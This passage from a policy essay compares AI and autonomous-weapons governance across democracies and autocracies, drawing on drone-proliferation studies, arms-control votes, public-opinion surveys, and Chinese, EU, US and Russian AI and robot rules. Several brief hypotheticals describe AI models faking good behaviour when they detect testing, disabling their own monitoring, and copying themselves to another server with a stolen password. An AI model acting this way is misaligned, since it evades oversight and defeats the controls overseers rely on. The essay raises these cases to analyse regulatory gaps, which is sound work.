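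Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, which is tiny next to a tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate is rough, and a rule that delayed every new model by a year would have a much larger effect. In reply to the security claim, Abiri argues that less oversight also makes it easier for adversaries to spread disinformation and for small groups to make biological weapons. If every country deregulates to keep up, all of them become more vulnerable.

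People can want a democratic lead and still support regulation. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, a government with the power to block dangerous ones, and tighter export controls. A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by moving faster itself, and in principle this could give it room for stricter rules at home. The Trump administration has done nearly the reverse, citing the race as a reason to resist regulation while allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

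People have since used the race argument against Amodei too. After he called for slower AI development in September 2026, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised Trump's instincts on the subject instead. Any proposal to slow down can be criticized as helping China unless China is slowing down too.

### Evidence that could separate the sides

If the American lead grew to two years, we would have better evidence of whether leaders use their leads to improve safety. Supporters would have a much stronger case if companies then tested each model for longer, or if Congress made them. If companies kept releasing models at the same pace, the critics would look right. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided to delay training its next model. This shows that a company can slow down with a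 much smaller lead, but it is only one company and a delay of weeks.

China's behaviour, especially its timing, could also provide evidence. Suppose Beijing moved its best researchers into a secret state project and stopped them from publishing. If it did so soon after Washington tightened export controls, that would suggest the American effort to stay ahead had provoked a race. If it had started years earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh's account would be hard to defend. If the American lead on new and difficult tests kept growing after controls were tightened, that would count against Abiri's claim that leads cannot last.

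Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider whether smaller wars would push armies to use poorly controlled AI. They find it plausible but highly dependent on how much safety measures reduce a model's speed and capability. Engineers could measure this loss, and if it is small, neither a war nor an AI race gives anyone much reason to skip those measures.

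The likelihood that people will lose control of AI is the hardest thing to establish in advance. A model that behaves well in every test may have done so because it detected that it was being tested, and researchers cannot safely release a superintelligence to see what it does.

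## What statistics and surveys show about regime type

Arguments from incentives and from single cases can support almost any view of regime type, so some political scientists have compared many countries at once. Armies do not publish how often officers overrule targeting software, so researchers use data they can observe, such as which states own armed drones, how governments vote on arms control, and what citizens tell pollsters. Drone purchases and treaty votes are only proxies, and none of these studies measures how tightly a state controls its systems.

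### Who obtains armed drones

Fuhrmann and Horowitz's *Droning On* (2017) used the first systematic data on the spread of drones. It found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that combine features of the two. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones of any kind, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries got the most sophisticated ones.

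Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that autocrats may want unmanned systems because they distrust the army, and elected leaders because they fear casualties. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schornig argue that the interests and norms usually credited with making democracies peaceful also make unmanned systems attractive to them, and that relying on these systems could make democracies more likely to go to war.

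Researchers who test only whether drones become more common as countries become more democratic could miss this pattern. If 20 percent of autocracies, 5 percent of mixed regimes and 20 percent of democracies had armed drones, a straight line fitted to those figures would be flat, and a reader could wrongly conclude that regime type made no difference.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) studied which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect through 2010. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the export market. States that seek status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

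The finding for the early years is weaker than it sounds because only three countries had armed drones before 2011: the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. All three are democracies, but three cases are too few to estimate much from. The difference from the 2017 result may also come partly from how the researchers grouped countries. If autocracies often want drones and mixed regimes rarely do, combining them as "non-democracies" averages a high figure with a low one.

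### When supply looks like preference

The same three researchers explained the change after 2010 in a November 2020 Foreign Affairs article, reprinted by Al Majalla as *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. Eighteen countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. Over the same period, the United States exported armed drones only to France. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

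Export rules account for much of this. A 1987 agreement on missiles obliged the United States to refuse most exports of drones that could carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. China is not a formal member and says its export models fall just below those limits. The American drone export policy of 2015 also required buyers to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, has said that one of China's advantages as a seller is that it makes no demands about other governments' "status and internal policies".

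The effect of such rules can look like a difference in what governments want. Suppose ten of 40 democracies and ten of 40 autocracies want armed drones. The American supplier approves a sale to one democracy. The Chinese supplier will sell to anyone, but most of the democracies are American allies and won't buy from it, so it sells to one democracy and eight autocracies. Autocracies are now four times as likely to own armed drones, although the same number of governments in each group wanted them.

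However, supply and preference are partly linked. A ruler who plans to use drones against people at home has a good reason to choose a seller that doesn't ask about it. That would be a real difference between types of government, but it concerns public accountability more than a preference for drones. Purchase records cannot show which of these motives led to a sale.

The three researchers' data end in 2019, and later data could help show whether supply or preference explains the pattern. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the 1987 agreement so that it could export slower drones more easily, and Turkey was also selling more of them. If supply explains the pattern, the gap between democracies and non-democracies should have narrowed since then, as the researchers expected. If the gap is still as wide, preference becomes a more likely explanation.

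The trade figures Büyüksavaş used, which pointed weakly towards more accountable leaders, have another flaw, because exporting and importing governments often report different numbers. Even perfect figures would be little help in measuring autonomy, since most armed drones of the 2010s had a pilot on the ground who chose the target. A dictatorship with fifty such drones might require a general to approve every strike, while a democracy with five might let a captain decide.

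### Votes on arms control

Tobias Risse's 2025 study, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, examines what governments say they want to limit. Risse used UN General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016, coded 1,178 resolutions by hand and added data on their sponsors. More democratic states were more likely to support limits on conventional weapons, but democracy had no overall link to support for limits on nuclear weapons. Democracies were more favourable to nuclear initiatives from other democracies and less favourable to those from non-democracies.

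Risse thinks democratic institutions and norms encourage cooperation on conventional weapons but only selective trust on nuclear ones. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons as conventional weapons in the CCW talks, but a government that expects AI to decide the next major war may treat them more like nuclear weapons and consider who is proposing a limit before deciding whether to support it.

General Assembly resolutions on arms control are also not binding, so a government can vote for restraint while its army buys any weapons it wants. The votes are probably a better measure of a state's public position than of its plans.

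*Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (2025) uses the same kind of voting data and finds that states with a major power as a rival support arms control less, but only if they are not major powers themselves. This differs from what the race models might suggest. For a major power, such a rivalry increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of an agreement, and the two roughly cancel out. A small state facing a much stronger enemy may be unwilling to give up any weapon that could help it.

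### The governments that refuse a ban

If autonomous weapons were like other conventional weapons, Risse's result would suggest that democracies favour a ban. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) reports a January 2026 count by the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons. The team listed 127 countries in favour of a ban, 53 without a clear position and twelve opposed: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

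Nine of the twelve choose their governments in competitive elections. The list includes close American allies and two of America's main adversaries, so neither regime type nor alliance easily explains it. Estonia and Poland, which both border Russia, fit the finding about weaker states with a powerful rival. Most of Africa and Latin America, which contain many democracies and many autocracies, support a ban. A campaign has an interest in overcounting its supporters but no obvious reason to invent opponents.

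The twelve states seem more alike in their armed forces than in their constitutions. Several build advanced weapons, and others expect to fight a stronger neighbour. Ondřej Rosendorf, who studied what predicts a state's support for a ban, drew a similar lesson about the countries that matter most. In a passage quoted on Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research, Rosendorf warned that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States if campaigners kept insisting on a prohibition.

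A government can oppose a ban and still use the weapons carefully. It might refuse a treaty because it doubts that its rivals would comply, yet require an officer to approve every strike.

### What the public accepts

The case against authoritarian states assumes that voters in a democracy would object to loosely controlled weapons. The best recent test of this assumption is a survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Between January and March 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 internet users in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses involved lethal force, and the six varied in how much autonomy they gave the AI.

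In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the lowest rating to a defensive system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but that system's average fell below the scale's midpoint only in the United Kingdom. The averages for four of the countries show how much the answers depend on the question.

| | Germany | France | Italy | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 | 5.08 |
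| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
| AI system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 | 3.89 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.14 | 6.13 |

These publics rate an autonomous weapon close to the middle of the scale when the question describes it as a defence system on a battlefield, although the last row alone would suggest that they reject such weapons almost completely. Jungherr and colleagues point out that an offensive weapon would probably score lower. People seem sincere about the principle but don't apply it strictly, which gives a government a lot of room to present a new weapon as defensive.

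Many respondents also had no opinion on some of the uses. In France, only 567 of the 1,000 rated all six. The researchers estimated the missing ratings from people's other answers, which is a standard method, but the averages may still make public opinion look more settled than it is.

### China, Taiwan and the missing autocracies

Differences between countries accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in support for military AI, and differences between people in the same country for the rest. A country's average typically differed from the overall average by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, while individuals differed from their own country's average by more than a point. Nearly half of the variation between countries disappeared when Jungherr and colleagues controlled for people's views on AI, military force and world politics, along with their age, gender and education.

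This suggests that nationality has little effect on what people think about military AI. It is much weaker evidence about regime type, because China was the only non-democracy in the survey. Support was higher in China than in Europe, and people there distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. But the same was true in Taiwan, a democracy that fears a Chinese attack, so the type of government is unlikely to be the reason for the higher support in both places.

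*Mind over Metal* (2026), by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that found the highest support for autonomous weapons in China. That result would be easy to misread without evidence from Taiwan. The experiment varied what respondents read about the risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Earlier experiments had relied mostly on Americans and often used terrorists as the target, which may have inflated approval.

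The Peace Research Center Prague summary reports that information about the risk affected people similarly in all four countries, and that the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. These results are more reliable than the comparison between countries because people were randomly assigned to read different versions, so the groups should not differ systematically in any other way. People were not randomly assigned to countries, so the higher support in China could come from the political system, what the media report, enthusiasm for technology, or what people feel safe telling a pollster.

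A survey of this kind cannot settle the question if it covers only one autocracy. It would need to cover several, preferably including some that are poor, some that face no serious enemy and some where the army rules.

### Whether a rival changes people's minds

Surveys give the argument from rivalry some support, though not uniformly. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. The public is meant to restrain an elected government, but it may stop doing so once it hears about a rival's programme.

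In the nine-country survey, people who worried more about the risks of AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. One explanation they offer is the security dilemma. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and expects other countries to build it anyway, may want their own army to have it too. Another is that some people see AI as important, in both good and bad ways. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

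In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of the weapons, but the effect was small. Going from complete trust in Russia to none raised support by only about 0.3 points, compared with about one point for going from the most dovish to the most hawkish views and about 2.7 points for going from the lowest to the highest opinion of AI's benefits. Distrust of a particular rival seems to matter much less than whether someone likes AI. People with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

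### An older poll, and polling under censorship

An Ipsos poll from December 2020 is still widely quoted because it covers more countries, including Russia. Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* reports that 62 percent of the nearly 19,000 people polled in 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Opposition was 58 percent in Russia, 55 percent in the United States and 53 percent in China. It was lowest in two democracies, France at 47 percent and India at 36 percent.

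The campaign commissioned the poll, and according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), the samples represented the general population in only 18 of the countries. Each sample had between 500 and 1,000 people. With 500 people in each country, chance alone could produce the five-point gap between Russia and China. The order of countries also changed between polls. Opposition had been 60 percent in China and 52 percent in the United States two years earlier, in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019).

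Censorship makes all the Russian and Chinese figures harder to interpret. Respondents who suspect that the authorities might see their answers may say whatever seems safe. In China the safe answer isn't obvious, since approving of the army's new technology sounds loyal, but so does repeating the official line that a human commander has the final say. Even an honest answer may reflect censorship, because the respondent may never have read an argument against the weapons.

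Pollsters can reduce people's fear of answering honestly, but not the effect of what they have been allowed to read. In a list experiment, half the respondents see three harmless statements and the other half see those three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to say whether they agree with the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.9, about 40 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

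Even where people can answer surveys freely, governments may not follow public opinion. By January 2026, twelve governments opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Ipsos had polled nine of those countries in 2020, and in eight of them, all except India, a majority opposed the use of such weapons. Seven of those eight are democracies. Some people who opposed the weapons may not have wanted a treaty, and opinion may have changed in five years. Few voters choose a government by its position on autonomous weapons, so a democratic government can probably ignore this majority without much risk at the next election.

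## National AI strategies and civilian rules compared

Governments also write rules for the AI that people use at home and at work. They publish these rules and their national AI strategies, which makes both easier to study than weapons. They are still imperfect evidence of what governments do, because strategies are partly promotional and regulators may never enforce some laws.

The rules of China, the United States, the European Union and Russia can be compared by asking what a developer must test before releasing a system, who can stop the system, who hears about accidents, and whether the government justifies its rules on grounds of safety, political order or competition.

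### What China means by "controllable"

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan that called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it described AI as a new focus of international competition. The State Council also expected AI to help keep society stable, partly by detecting changes in the public mood. Xi Jinping used the same three adjectives when he spoke to the Politburo in April 2025, and they appear again in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

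"Controllable" can mean that people can predict and stop a system (technical control), or that China can build and maintain it without foreign suppliers. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which translates a government policy from May 2026, notes the weight officials give to domestic operating systems and open-source chips. An erratic Chinese model could meet this second standard, which a reliable imported model would fail. The word also has a political side, as *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists among the Party's fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control.

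The technical meaning has become more prominent since 2024. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, publishes a framework on AI safety each September. It wrote *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) partly to carry out a Chinese diplomatic initiative. In the 2025 revision, the committee asked for human control at critical stages of AI systems, so that people keep the final decision. It also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a major leap, according to China Daily (2025). Wang combined political and technical reasons, saying the framework would protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

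TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds an appendix on agents, AI programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In the preface, the committee says that AI has begun to improve itself and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control. Yet the opening principles put innovation and development first.

None of these frameworks is binding. In an interview published in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared the latest one to a measuring stick. A regulator can assess a company against it, so the company has a reason to comply before any law requires it.

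### Laws, plans and bills

China has no general AI law, though the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the national planning agency was speeding up work on one in July 2026. Regulators have written binding rules for particular services. Rules on generative AI services offered to the public have applied since August 2023, and rules on AI that imitates a human personality for sustained emotional interaction followed in July 2026. The May 2026 policy on AI agents is softer, mostly setting goals for regulators and companies.

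The European Union's AI Act, a general law adopted in 2024, bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. It does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. An armed patrol robot built for an army would therefore fall outside the Act, but would come under it if the army removed the rifle and gave the robot to the police. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment passed in July 2026 moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028.

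The US government has set out its approach to AI in a plan rather than a law. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, that July. The plan is meant to speed up AI development, build data centres and spread American technology abroad. Without a federal law, some states have passed their own. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026, and Merits & Tree reports that the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law in July. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

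Members of Congress disagree about whether to tighten or loosen federal regulation of AI. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to put their systems through a federal evaluation programme before deployment. In the same month Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules.

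President Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in 2019 and amended it in February 2024. It mainly lists goals for 2030, including raising the share of Russians who trust AI to at least 80 percent, from 55 percent in 2022. In the amended text, officials blame "unfriendly" states for restricting Russia's access to the technology. In July 2026, the State Duma passed a bill to regulate AI, according to Merits & Tree, so the strategy is no longer the only guide to Russian policy.

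### Tests before release

Of the four, China has the strictest rules for launching a chatbot, but its tests mostly concern what the chatbot writes. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess its security and register with the regulator. Under technical requirements that TC260 issued in 2024, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The risks include undermining socialist values, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They do not include loss of control, so a model that gave acceptable answers could pass even if it tried to switch off its own monitoring.

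The policy on agents may change this in some sectors. Regulators are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive fields, and to require registration, testing and recalls in those fields. For entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves.

European rules pay more attention to dangerous abilities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, but they do not need permission to release a model. High-risk systems will need documented testing and risk management, though in most cases the company will certify its own work.

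No federal statute requires an American company to test a general-purpose model before release. Biden's order previously required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. The state does not decide whether the results are good enough and relies on journalists, researchers and customers to read them, so SB 53 depends more on public accountability than the Chinese system does.

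### Who can stop a system

Chinese officials want users to have final say over what an AI agent does. Their policy distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's permission, and those it may make alone. A shopping agent, for instance, might compare prices on its own, need permission to pay, and be barred from taking out a loan. Officials also want tools that can detect forbidden actions, block them and undo the damage.

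Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents rest on unrealistic assumptions. They argue that people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down. These controls work on an agent that stays within its limits, but the fear is about one that finds a stolen password and copies itself to a second server, where the first account's spending cap doesn't apply. TC260 seems more concerned than these experts, since it now asks people to watch for AI that improves itself.

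The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to include a stop button or similar control so that the person in charge can interrupt the system. National authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system, and the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 is weaker on this point because it lets the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation but gives no official the power to take a model off the market.

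All these powers let governments stop companies, but rules that restrain governments themselves are much harder to find. The AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. Some American cities also limit it, but no federal law does. Chinese policy instead promotes AI agents in policing, the courts and the guidance of public opinion. Russia's exemption for police use of biometric data similarly leaves the state less restricted.

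### Who hears about accidents

Under most of these rules, accident reports go to officials, who may or may not tell the public. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar New York law, which the governor signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. Companies with high-risk systems in the EU will have 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days to report a death.

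Chinese deadlines are shorter for cyberattacks. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident. Generative AI providers must also report illegal content they discover. In Russia, companies can test AI under relaxed rules if they have liability insurance. An official commission can investigate if a test harms someone.

An incident report that only the regulator sees can still improve technical control, because the regulator can order a repair and warn other companies, but it does little for public accountability. California's office is supposed to publish anonymised summaries, from which voters would learn how many serious incidents there were but not whose models caused them. A Chinese regulator may learn of a failure sooner, but Chinese newspapers have much less freedom to ask what the regulator did about it.

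### The same rivalry and different rules

All four governments mention competition. The White House put competition in the title of its plan. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes robots a main driver of economic growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China makes AI powered robots core of national strategy*. The State Council wants more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027. Abiri notes that the European Commission committed in 2025 to making Europe a global leader in AI. Russian officials write about technological independence.

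The European Union, the United States and China give partly different reasons for their AI policies. European legislators put the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights in the first article of the AI Act. The White House plan includes a programme to evaluate powerful models for national security risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Chinese officials cite both safety and social stability.

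Rivalry therefore explains why all three governments hurried better than it explains the rules they chose. Under similar pressure, China made chatbot companies register, the EU passed a broad law and then delayed part of it, and the US government tried to stop states from regulating AI. Anu Bradford's 2023 book *Digital Empires*, which Abiri cites, describes three rival models, driven by the market in the United States, the state in China and individual rights in Europe. This description fits the documents fairly well, but the rules don't divide simply between democracies and autocracies. The EU's pre-release requirements are in some ways closer to China's than to the US government's.

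Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect AI rules around the world to stay largely fragmented. They warn that governments could weaken their rules to attract companies. The delay in Europe may be an early example of this, though companies and regulators also needed more time to prepare.

### A humanoid robot at home

Suppose a company wants to sell a walking robot that brings drinks and helps an elderly person out of a chair. It weighs as much as an adult, has cameras in its head and runs on a large AI model. It could hurt someone if it falls over, grips too hard or misunderstands an instruction.

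Chinese companies had developed over 400 humanoid robot models by July 2026, more than half the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). China's first six national standards for these robots take effect in April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows that they carry the label GB/T, which means compliance is voluntary.

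Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of the numerical requirements. Near people, a robot should move no faster than half a metre per second, about half the speed of a stroll. It should update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second. With one arm, it should pick up rigid objects at least 90 percent of the time and soft or fragile ones at least 85 percent. E Lei, whose centre led the work on movement, described the figures as a minimum standard. A buyer can learn more from them about whether a robot works than about whether it is safe.

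China may adopt stricter rules for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited comments, due by 9 December, on a plan to write nine mandatory standards (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). The standards are not yet binding. Their subjects include electrical and mechanical safety, data recording and ethics (Stan, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, 2026). The ethics standard would require a robot to identify itself as a robot the whole time it is on. Its user could switch off its emotional mode with one touch, and would have to agree before any intimate contact. Two days before MIIT invited comments, the science ministry issued ethics guidelines under which researchers should make sure that people can take over a robot and suspend or end what it is doing (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent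 robot research, development*, 2026).

A two-legged robot is harder to stop safely than a factory arm. When the power is cut, the arm's brakes hold it still, but the two-legged robot falls and may land on someone nearby. European machinery law requires an emergency stop that works quickly "without creating additional risks", which may be difficult for a heavy robot that has to balance. The robot might need to sit down before losing power, leaving the software that has just malfunctioned in control of its legs for a few more seconds. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting a standard for robots of this kind.

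A new EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If a robot relies on self-learning software for a safety function, such as not crushing a hand, an outside body must assess that function before the robot goes on sale. In the United States, the manufacturer could sell the same robot without anyone's approval, but would probably seek certification under a voluntary standard such as UL 3300 because shops and insurers may ask for it.

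| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Voluntary humanoid standards from April 2027; nine mandatory ones proposed | Safety assessment, by an outside body if software learns a safety function | No general approval; voluntary certification |
| Stopping the robot | Guidelines for researchers call for human takeover and shutdown | Emergency stop required by law | Voluntary standards |
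| After a serious injury | Maker reports to the provincial market regulator within two working days | Maker reports to national authorities without undue delay | Maker reports a dangerous defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours |

A European buyer has the best protection on paper, while a Chinese buyer may eventually have rules that fit humanoids more closely. Protection also depends on the courts. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court has said that AI software providers are liable only if they were at fault, but it applies a harsher standard to robots. An injured American can sue the manufacturer for a defective product, and manufacturers' fear of a large award may partly substitute for the approval process used elsewhere.

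Robot makers also help write the Chinese standards. The founder of Unitree and a co-founder of Agibot are deputy chairs of the 65-member national committee on humanoids, according to TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025). They know the machines better than officials do, but they have a reason to prefer standards their own robots already meet. Manufacturers have a similar influence on technical standards in Europe and the United States.

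### Control of information and control of machines

One way to tell a safety rule from a political one is to ask who suffers if the rule fails. A rule that stops a Chinese chatbot from accurately describing the 1989 killings in Beijing protects the Communist Party, since the answer would not harm the user and the software would be working correctly. A rule that stops the chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas protects strangers who might otherwise be killed.

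China's binding AI rules and its guidance have different priorities. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the binding rules have been driven mainly by control of politically sensitive content, and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI mostly in frameworks that companies don't have to follow. Sheehan and Singer expect these officials to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than American officials would, as they did with labels for AI-generated content, so the gap between the rules and the guidance may narrow.

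Many rules both protect users and serve the state's interests. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes draft rules on AI companions that barred obscenity and violence, along with content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activity. Some problems with companions affect users directly, as when a lonely teenager cannot stop talking to one, but a companion that discusses an unregistered church is mainly a problem for the authorities.

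Robots raise the same difficulty, though less obviously. The proposed ethics standard would give each robot a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. A platform in Beijing has been able to assign such identities since June 2026, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that a national standard from the same month gives software agents identities too. A robot's identifier would be useful after the robot breaks someone's arm, but combined with recordings from a living room, it could also help the police find out who attended a meeting there. The proposed standard would require consent, encryption and deadlines for deleting data, but these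 limits would protect dissidents only if they applied to the police as well as to the manufacturer.

Democratic governments also take an interest in what models write. Under the White House plan, federal agencies were to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to AI risks. These measures affect what agencies buy and what officials recommend, whereas China decides which chatbots the public may use, but neither approach makes models easier to predict or stop.

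### Enforcement

Chinese regulators enforce their rules on content and labels. In 2026 they penalised apps including the video editor Jianying for labelling violations, according to Mills. In the first phase of a campaign that year, they acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, Merits & Tree reports. These figures measure the amount of enforcement rather than its effect on safety, because a missing label counts the same as a dangerous product.

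Companies often act before regulators do. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) describes how ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off the custom agents in their chatbots by 15 July, when China's rules on humanlike AI took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested because they lost their chat histories. The rules exempt customer service and workplace assistants, so the companies may have removed more than the law required.

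In November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a "self-discipline" pact on AI agents. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the effort, so a large company might have found it awkward to refuse. The signatories promised better security and user protection, and faster deployment of agents in industry. If those aims conflict, the pact gives injured users little recourse because it is voluntary.

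In Europe, the gap between the written rules and practice is mostly due to delay, since a company can sell a high-risk system for more than a year before the postponed duties apply. In the United States, developers have to follow state laws while the federal government tries to overturn them. In 2025, Trump dismissed three of the five members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which would handle a dangerous household robot.

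Foreign rules can make up for some of the gaps in domestic ones. A Chinese company that wants to sell its humanoid in Germany has to give it a safe emergency stop, whatever Chinese or American law requires. Once engineers have worked out how to make the robot sit down before it switches off, the company has little reason to leave that feature out of the robots it sells at home.

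## Military rules on autonomy and their use in war

Civilian AI rules mostly leave out the armed forces, which write their own. The United States has published detailed rules on autonomy in weapons. China and Russia have published little beyond the positions they take in international talks, and Britain falls in between. None of the four has publicly ruled out every weapon that selects its own targets. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran provide more evidence of what armies do in practice, although much of it comes from the armies themselves or from anonymous officials.

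### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticised it for not defining "appropriate". American officials have answered that the right amount of judgement differs from one weapon to another. A ship's crew can safely assume that a missile diving at them is hostile, but an officer sending a drone over a town needs to know much more.

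The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the 2023 revision does not use it either. An officer can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where to launch a weapon, how long it may operate and what it may attack. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the officer intended, it must stop or request more input from an operator.

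The other requirements are mostly about technical control. Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it. They must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training and a clear way to switch functions off. The directive requires unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels" rather than the lowest possible level, because the weapon must still do its job.

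An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The weapon must go through both reviews again if its software, its intended targets or the places where it will operate change substantially.

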